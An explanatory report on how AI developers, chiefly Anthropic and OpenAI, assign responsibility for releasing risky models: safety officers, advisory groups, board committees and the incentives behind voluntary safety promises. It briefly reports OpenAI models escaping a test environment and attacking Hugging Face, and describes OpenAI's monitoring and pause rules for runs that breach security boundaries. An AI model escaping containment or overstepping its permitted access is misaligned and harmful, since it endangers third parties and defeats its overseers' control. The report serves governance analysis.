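# Internal accountability at AI developers: executive responsibility, annual policy reviews and external scrutiny

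## What is accountability inside an AI company, and when is a voluntary promise credible?

Internal accountability at an AI developer is the arrangements that make particular people inside the company answer for its decisions about risky models. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind, have published policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting against its developer's intentions. In these policies, the companies name who decides whether a model goes ahead, promise regular reviews and allow some outside checking. Most of these promises began as voluntary ones, which the company wrote, interprets and can usually rewrite. Whether an outsider has reason to rely on them depends a good deal on who would notice a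 breach and what would happen to the company afterwards.

### The parts of accountability

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public institutions. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same idea to AI and emphasizes the forum's powers to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, divides the relationship into five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and treats accountability as absent if any one of them is missing. For a company's safety promises, accountability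 requires someone with a duty, a body they must answer to, information that body can check, and a consequence if the answer is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, shows how these fit together. According to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before staff could use an early version widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Internal use began on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. In a parallel formal risk assessment, subject experts wrote up what the model could do, colleagues commented, and the papers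 went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who carries out Anthropic's safety policy, for a final determination. The company concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

Responsibility and accountability come apart here. The experts who ran the tests are responsible for the work, so a botched test is their failure. The RSO is accountable for the judgement that rests on those tests, and has to answer for it even where the fault lay in a test that someone else ran. A manager can hand the work down the line, but the duty to answer stays where it was. (Company documents do not always respect the distinction. Anthropic's own policy describes the RSO as "responsible for the implementation of this policy".)

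The decision had at least two of the four parts, a duty and a forum. The duty was fairly definite, because Anthropic had bound itself to publish an analysis whenever it released a model "significantly more capable" than those it had already assessed. The forum is described in the text now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and the RSO approve each Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the overall danger from the company's models. They then pass the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board.

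There is less checkable information. The model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests, and Anthropic concedes in the system card that its judgements of capability "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". A director who wanted to check the RSO's conclusion would largely be checking an opinion. The governance section of the policy provides for "appropriate and proportional corrective action" once the company has substantiated a report of noncompliance, but it states no penalty for an executive who simply judges badly.

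Anthropic notes that its policy did not require its most conspicuous act of caution, keeping the model off general sale. Nobody would therefore have had to answer under the policy for putting it on general sale.

### Safety frameworks and where their promises came from

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses severe risks from its models and decides whether to proceed. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The core is usually a conditional rule. The company picks a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. It promises to have certain protections in place once a model crosses the threshold, and to stop if they are not ready.

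*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research group that introduced the concept, lists twelve companies with such a policy as of December 2025. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include something METR counts as accountability, but an intention to set up oversight is enough to qualify.

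Three documents from 2023 and 2024 supplied most of the governance language, and they differ in how much of the accountability relationship they contain. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed eight commitments at the request of the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, such as red-teaming (hiring people to attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and publishing reports on what new models can do. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. The text doesn't make a named officer responsible for the commitments, give boards a duty or set a penalty for breaking them. The Associated Press pointed out the same day, in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard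 agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

That omission measurably affected what outsiders could find out. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They used only what the companies had published by the end of that year. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

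A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which does not show that the company broke it. A company may have excellent security and good reasons for keeping quiet about it. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the signatories had never agreed to publish proof of what they did. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the companies behaved and much better evidence of how much the public could check. Eighteen months after the first signatures, the public had no means of confirming about half of what the companies had promised.

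Anthropic went further on September 19, 2023, with the first RSP, which it wrote with advice from METR (then called ARC Evals). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. A page of "procedural commitments" explained how the policy would be overseen. The RSO would report every quarter to the board and the LTBT, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation". The board would have to approve changes to the policy after consulting the LTBT. Before reaching the next safety level, the company would set up a way for staff to report noncompliance anonymously. It would also manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. These commitments supplied much of what had been missing, including an actor, a forum and a flow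 of information between them. But all three were inside the company, and the policy did not mention any power for the forum to punish. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, including its central pledge.

The third document, agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, spread the idea across the industry. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government, a co-host, described the agreement as building on the American commitments, and all eight of those reappear in it in condensed form. The Seoul agreement also added a separate heading for accountability. In the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertake to set up internal rules for accountability and governance, keep those rules under review, decide who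 is responsible for what, and provide "sufficient resources" for meeting their risk commitments. They also agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking the company's "adherence to that framework".

Because the clause says "if at all", a company that lets no outsider near its models can satisfy it by admitting as much. Each company also decides what resources are sufficient and sets the risk thresholds that trigger its duty to stop. Still, the commitments did produce documents. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, issued ahead of the French summit, describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to leadership and a board committee with authority to delay a release. Other signatories produced no such document. METR's list from December 2025,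 ten months after the deadline, includes ten of the original sixteen signatories and omits IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Publishing a framework was the easiest promise in the agreement for an outsider to check, and the agreement contained no penalty for breaking it.

### A test of credibility

Suppose that a company cares only about its own interests and has made a promise that is costly to keep. It will keep the promise when

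gain from breaking it < chance that someone catches the breach × loss if they do.

In a hypothetical case, a company has promised to hold back a new model until a safety measure is ready. The measure is three months late, and waiting would cost the company $200 million in profit. If it broke the promise and was found out, the lost customers, staff departures and legal trouble would cost it $1 billion. With a 10% chance of being found out, the expected loss is $100 million, half the gain from releasing the model, so the company releases it. The promise becomes credible once that chance passes 20%.

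"Catching" a breach takes two steps, because somebody has to see it and somebody with power has to act. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of companies that sell AI systems and the customers who come to depend on them, also concludes that accountability needs both verifiability and the power to act on what someone has verified. In the invented example, the 10% might combine a 60% chance that someone sees the breach with a one-in-six chance that anyone then acts. An audit that raises the first figure to 90% brings the total only to 15%, and the company still breaks its word, so better inspection alone may not be enough to make a promise credible. If the first figure stays at 60% but a stronger board raises the second to one in two, the total reaches 30%, the expected loss is $300 million, and the company waits.

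The tools that companies and governments have proposed act on different terms of the inequality.

| Tool | Term it should raise | How |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Chance of catching a breach | A reviewer compares the company's records with its own policy |
| Internal audit | Chance of catching a breach | A department independent of management tests controls and reports to the board |
| External audit or review | Chance of catching a breach; loss, if the findings are public | An outside organisation examines evidence that the public cannot see |
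| Staff reports | Chance of catching a breach | People who saw the decision tell someone who can act on it |
| Law | Loss; also the chance, where it compels disclosure | Fines, lawsuits and reporting duties |

In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, independent audit rights help because they bypass the ordinary monitoring that a dependent customer has let slip, and penalties tied to actual harm still have some effect where detection is poor. But an auditor who relies on the company for access and fees may do little to improve detection, and a small fine adds little deterrence. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework. That maximum is half a percent of the gain in the example.

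A company can also make its promise to wait more credible by lowering the cost of waiting. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to plan its finances around a possible pause could have this effect. If preparation had cut the cost from $200 million to $80 million in the earlier example, the original 10% chance of trouble would have been enough to make waiting worthwhile. Competition raises the cost, because a delay is more expensive when rivals are about to release something similar.

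The test does not account for sincerity. Some people who run AI companies believe AI is dangerous and would keep a promise even when they stood to gain by breaking it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, which its policy did not require, is weak evidence of such motives, because a company also has legal and commercial reasons to keep a tool for breaking into web browsers off the open market. Outsiders cannot observe sincerity directly, and it can change with the people in charge or the pressure on them. This is a reason to want the inequality to hold even at a company whose leaders are sincere.

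The test's more serious omission is vagueness. It assumes that people can recognise a breach, and for many of these promises they can't. In 2023 the signatories agreed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is hard to say what would count as breaking that promise, and if nobody can say, the chance of catching a breach is zero and the size of the loss no longer matters. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, found the same problem in later, longer documents. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. The study covers what the companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse.

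Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Some existing promises come close, such as a quarterly report to the board or Anthropic's current commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, because it is easy to check whether they were kept. But these promises are about procedure, and a company could deliver every report on time and still be wrong about whether its model is safe to release.

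## Who is responsible for what, from engineers to the chief executive?

Anyone who wants to hold a company to its safety promises has to know who makes each decision. Suppose a company wants to sell a newly trained model that, in early tests, found and exploited software flaws without human help. At Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published the most about their procedures, staff pass the question of whether to release the model up from the people who run the tests to the chief executive. The two companies give quite different powers to the people in between.

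### Anthropic: one report and two approvals

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. Anthropic asks these colleagues to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans to develop or release the model can proceed. Afterwards, the board and the LTBT receive the decision, the report and the criticism.

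Sending the criticism to the board is sensible because directors who received only the finished report would be reading management's case for its own decision. The comments can show them where the company's experts disagreed. Anthropic also promises to give the full final report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance, so a fair number of people could notice if the executives' conclusion did not fit the test results.

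Ordinarily, though, the board and the LTBT learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The RSO makes judgement calls about the policy's meaning, including whether this argument plays "a major role", and is also one of the two executives whose decision the board would then have to approve. An executive who would rather not ask the board therefore has a reason to present the argument as a minor one.

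The procedure is also less clear for a release that falls between two Risk Reports. The section on reports has the chief executive and the RSO make the "ultimate determination" about deployment plans together, but the section on governance lists approving deployment decisions as a duty of the RSO, without mentioning the chief executive. There is also no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

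What the responsible officers have to decide has also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's original promise to pause depended on fixed levels of capability and the protections matched to them. An officer applying that rule mostly had to establish whether the model had reached a level and whether the protections existed. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead committed to explaining in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its reason is that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. That is a fair reason to rely on judgement, and doing so makes the identity and independence of the people judging more important.

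### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The RSO has six listed duties:

1. to propose changes to the policy when they are needed;
2. to approve decisions about developing or deploying models, using the company's risk assessments;
3. to check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, fit the policy;
4. to oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
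5. to receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
6. to make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

The third duty is easy to overlook. If Anthropic promises a large customer a new model by a certain date, delaying the model for safety reasons becomes more expensive. An officer who reads the contract before anyone signs it can keep the company from making such a promise.

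The power to interpret the policy may be the greatest power Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes flexibility as the current policy's basic design principle, and the more flexible a rule is, the more its effect depends on who interprets it.

According to the website AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) when the company revised its policy in October 2024. His predecessor was Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan appears to be the latest holder on the public record, but readers cannot confirm from the current policy who holds the post in December 2026, because Anthropic describes the RSO there only as "a designated member of staff". The policy contains no rule about who appoints the officer, how long the appointment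 lasts or who can end it.

These omissions affect how freely the RSO can refuse a release. An employee whom the chief executive can remove at will is in a weak position to say no. A co-founder probably has more standing and would be harder to remove quietly. But a chief science officer has helped to build the models, and a co-founder normally has much to gain from the company's success.

### OpenAI: advice from a group, a decision by one person

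Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, sets out the company's procedure. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way, but no new edition seems to have appeared by December.

Under the framework, staff run automated tests on the model and compare the scores with levels OpenAI chose beforehand. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of company leaders from different departments. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs a closer look, for instance by outside specialists. Of the two thresholds, "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of risk.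 The hacking model in the example would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, with no human involved.

For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, what protections would prevent it, how well those protections work and what risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections inadequate and propose stronger ones. "OpenAI Leadership" accepts or rejects the recommendation. The framework defines this term as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

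The SAG has the authority to decide whether a doubtful case falls under the framework, approve the scenarios of harm that the company tests for, and determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model it finds to be High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one it finds to be Critical needs them during development. However, the SAG can only advise on what to do about its findings.

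Even as an adviser, the group depends on the person it advises. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable. But if a member gives unwelcome advice, leadership can decline to reappoint them at the end of the year without having to dismiss them or explain why.

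Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI explains in the framework that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot block a decision by failing to reach a view. The worry is legitimate, since an advisory group that could stall indefinitely would have an unintended veto. A deadline would have solved that problem, but OpenAI's rule lets leadership proceed without the SAG even when the group has caused no delay.

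OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore probably leave evidence inside the company. Outsiders would have less evidence, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but not the SAG's advice or whether leadership rejected it.

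### Astra: a real decision with no named decision maker

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a model then in development. A month earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

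OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

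These pauses delayed research and cost money, so they are good evidence that the company can stop work when a test result is alarming. It is hard to tell who stopped the work, because OpenAI uses "we" throughout both August announcements and does not mention what the SAG recommended, whether leadership accepted all of it, or whether the board took part.

For Critical hacking ability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company continued some Astra work under its new controls. This may well have been consistent with the rule, since on August 7 it had not confirmed that the threshold had been reached and it was introducing stricter security. But someone had to decide that the new controls were strict enough for work to continue, and the announcements do not make clear who did.

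### Legal responsibility at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties, while OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Section 6 of the newer framework, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish subsidiary's board of directors oversees the risks for European purposes. The section does not mention any individual executive.

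This is a normal way to allocate companies' legal duties, and it gives a regulator a specific organisation to pursue. It does much less for accountability inside the company. Making a subsidiary responsible does not identify who can explain why a test result was trusted, and a fine on the subsidiary may not affect the person who approved the release. For the details of deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B, which points to the chief executive or an unnamed designee.

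The two frameworks also cover different harms. The legal one includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework. The SAG's procedure in Appendix B covers the risks that the Preparedness Framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so it is unclear whether the SAG would have to assess a model unusually good at manipulating voters.

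The document comes closest to listing responsible officials in its section on how it can be changed. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel, the SAG and executive leadership may all propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. The right to propose updates does not make any of them accountable for a release.

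### Other developers

The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI mostly assign decisions to groups or broad categories of executive. The comparison below uses the 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these texts often, so the rules in force in December 2026 may differ. "Not disclosed" means the framework does not identify the person or body.

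| Company | Named officer | Advisory body | Final decision maker | Who can halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSO; holder not named in the policy | No standing body; internal experts and reviewers comment | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT when marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | None apart from the chief executive | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision |
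| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council | A corporate governance body; members not disclosed | The same body, by rejecting the safety case |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team; members not disclosed | The leadership team, by withholding approval |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed; refers to executive officers in charge of AI governance | Not disclosed | Those executive officers or their delegates | The same officers, by withholding approval |
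| xAI | Intends to assign "risk owners" by subject; holders not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Someone may still be responsible for a decision when a framework doesn't say who. Google and Microsoft are large companies with long-established approval procedures, and their staff presumably know whose approval they need. But outsiders have no particular person to question when a release goes wrong. Anthropic is the only one of the six to put a single officer in charge of carrying out the whole framework, so the design of that job deserves a closer look.

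### An approver who receives complaints

Suppose an Anthropic engineer discovers that a team skipped a required test before a release. The RSO approved the release, is one of the people who can receive the report, and decides whether the policy really required the test. This is a conflict of interest. Even an honest officer will find it hard to be neutral about whether their own approval was a mistake, and they can avoid admitting one by interpreting the policy so that there was no breach.

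One argument for the arrangement is that the RSO probably understands the policy better than anyone else in the company and can act on a complaint quickly, by withholding an approval or finding staff to repeat the test. An independent investigator would need time to learn what a skipped evaluation meant. If most breaches are small and accidental, a knowledgeable officer who can fix them at once may be more useful than a neutral investigator who can't.

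Anthropic has also limited the conflict by letting staff choose another recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company must document each report and what it found. It must also update the board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones, so an RSO who wanted to hide a complaint would have to mislead the board as well.

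The weak point is deciding which reports concern the RSO's conduct. Nearly every serious breach partly does, because the RSO oversees the whole policy. The engineer's complaint might look like an ordinary matter for the RSO because it is about a team that skipped a test, but it also concerns the RSO, who relied on that team's work. Anthropic could avoid most of this problem by sending any complaint about a release to someone who had no part in approving it.

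OpenAI has a similar problem. The SAG oversees whether the company follows the Preparedness Framework, but it also plays a central part in the procedure it oversees. If it misjudged a model's capabilities, it would be checking its own work. However, complaints go through the company's general policy for raising concerns, so they do not automatically go to the SAG.

### Sharing the decision with the chief executive

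Anthropic's arrangement has a second peculiarity, which is that its specialist officer decides together with the most powerful person in the company. Whether this adds any protection depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chief executive and the RSO would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 30% of the time. If they judge independently and both must agree, the chance that they approve it is

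0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

If the RSO always agrees with the chief executive, the chance remains 30%, so the second approval adds no protection. If either of them could approve alone, the chance would rise to 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%, which is worse than having one decision maker.

The policy's wording fits the first case best, since the report goes to both the chief executive and the RSO for approval. But even then the 9% is optimistic, because they both read the same report by the same specialists. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, both of them will probably miss it. A second approver helps most with errors of judgement, such as letting a launch date influence the reading of an ambiguous result, but only if the RSO can refuse the chief executive without losing the job.

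Sharing a decision can also make it unclear who is to blame for it. After an accident, the chief executive could say they relied on the RSO's expertise, and the RSO could say the decision was joint. But an RSO who decided alone would be a convenient scapegoat, and a chief executive who has approved the report cannot later claim not to have known what was in it. The chief executive also has the most influence over budgets and launch dates, so it would be odd to leave them out.

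On balance, a named officer seems useful even when the decision is shared. Directors know whom to summon, at least one executive is formally responsible for the policy, and that person's refusal or resignation would be a clear warning. The role would be more useful if Anthropic required the two decision-makers to record their views separately. At present they must share their "decision(s)" with the board, but the policy does not require either to record a disagreement they settled in private.

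OpenAI avoids the problem of joint blame by giving the final decision to one person, the chief executive. It weakens this advantage by letting the chief executive designate somebody else without promising to publish who that is. Microsoft's executives may delegate in the same way. Delegation is practical at a company that releases models every few weeks, but chief executives can also use it to distance themselves from an uncomfortable approval.

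Chief executives sometimes take public responsibility for a safety decision, though this is easier when the decision is cautious than when it is risky. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. He made the announcement in an essay under his own name, whereas OpenAI published its August announcements under the company's name.

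### Engineers and team leads

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Most of those people are researchers and engineers, and their companies have published very little about what any of them is accountable for.

In Anthropic's policy they appear as "internal subject matter experts" who draft the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who certifies that the tests ran properly, or who answers for a section that turns out to be wrong. A 2024 job advertisement gives slightly more detail about the level just below the RSO. Anthropic wanted a risk manager for its Responsible Scaling team who would track the main threats to meeting the policy's commitments, run "fire drills" to find weaknesses in its procedures, and help the RSO brief the executive team. The advertisement is two years old, and it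 does not establish whether the post still exists or what happens to a manager who misses a problem.

Individual engineers face the most definite constraints in security. In plans it described in 2024 as non-binding, Anthropic proposed that no employee should have standing high-level access to model weights. Anyone who needed the weights would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would receive only temporary access. Colleagues would review changes to production code, the security team would review changes to infrastructure, and an Executive Risk Council would oversee the security programme. Controls like these also record who asked for access and who approved it, so a particular person can be held to account later.

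OpenAI has published an unusually precise rule for working staff, which it introduced after the Hugging Face attack. Automated monitors now watch its more capable models during training and testing with tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the problem is likely to be a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A suspicious run could therefore continue for about an hour before staff are expected to stop it.

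The rule is good because a breach would be easy to recognise from the logs. But three teams share the duty, so if the run continued into a third half-hour, each could say that it had expected one of the others to act. Responsibility is also unclear for the period before the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring then did not cover all the training and other model runs that used tools, but it does not say who decided which ones to leave out.

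In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. The company said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

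Both accounts agree that different people are responsible for different risks. Constantin objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. That could be a real loss for a model whose hacking skills make it harder to contain in other ways. But specialist leads make it clearer whom to ask about a failed biological test, and Jain is in a position to answer for the risks as a whole. There is no published description of her authority, such as whether she can stop a release herself or only report her concerns to the SAG.

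Companies have decent reasons not to publish the names of junior staff. Critics might harass them, spies might try to recruit them, and engineers who expect public blame may hide their mistakes. But a company can still publish its roles and their duties. OpenAI, for example, could say which team must pause a suspicious run and which role has the authority to restart it.

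## Can the board or anyone else overrule the chief executive?

In an ordinary company, the board hires the chief executive and can fire them. It can also reverse individual decisions, but directors work part-time and get most of their information from management. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given special powers to a body that is supposed to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI's is a board committee that can halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has more influence than OpenAI's committee over who sits on the board, but less over any single model.

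### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began as an advisory body that made recommendations to the full board. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28, 2024, its members were board chair Bret Taylor, directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and chief executive Sam Altman. Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems, had resigned earlier that month and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". Fortune (2024) suggested that his criticism could bring scrutiny of Altman's role on the committee.

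Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and the committee and the full board would have authority to delay a release.

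The committee's present powers rest on a legal agreement. In October 2025 OpenAI, a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit business, turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated mission as well as shareholders. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object, and OpenAI accepted these terms among others:

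- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.
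- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The committee's power to ignore the thresholds is valuable. If tests put a new model just below the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires extra protection, but the committee doubts the tests, it can hold the model back without showing that anyone broke a rule.

Altman could not easily take these powers away. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the agreement alone. A California court would settle disputes.

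The scope of this power is less certain. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The agreement mentions halting "the release of models or AI systems", but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. The committee's remit includes model development, so it may also be able to stop a dangerous test or training run, though there is no public example of it doing so.

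#### Independence and staff

Nearly everyone on the nonprofit's board has also sat on the company's board. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued that this overlap badly weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, because its board members would mostly be dismissing themselves.

OpenAI agreed to reduce the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had one year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director for most of that year. OpenAI added two directors in July 2026, but they joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers large enough to appear on its website.

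In September the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to meet the requirement. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government, so he should be hard to mislead about a test result. If nobody else has left, the committee now has five members, two of whom are not directors of the company.

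Even those two have a financial interest to set aside. The Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and a cancelled release could reduce the money it has for its charitable work. The rule that directors consider only the mission is meant to address this, but outsiders cannot observe what a director considered.

The committee may also have no staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. If the committee has no staff, it depends on people who report to management for nearly all its technical evidence.

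### Has it ever delayed a release?

When OpenAI restructured, critics could reasonably doubt that anyone had used these powers. One of them, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Days later Kolter told Fortune (2025) that his committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, saying that its proceedings were confidential.

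Kolter answered the question in May 2026, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Musk alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and the jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had caused many other delays by asking for information or data before its final review, and that management had not pushed back.

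This is good evidence that the committee does something, because Kolter was under oath and describing his own work, although he also had an interest in showing that the committee was effective. He gave few details, so it is hard to tell how strict the committee is. A two-day delay over a missing document would be quite different from a two-month delay over a dangerous capability. Management also went along with the requests, so it is still unclear what would happen if Altman refused one.

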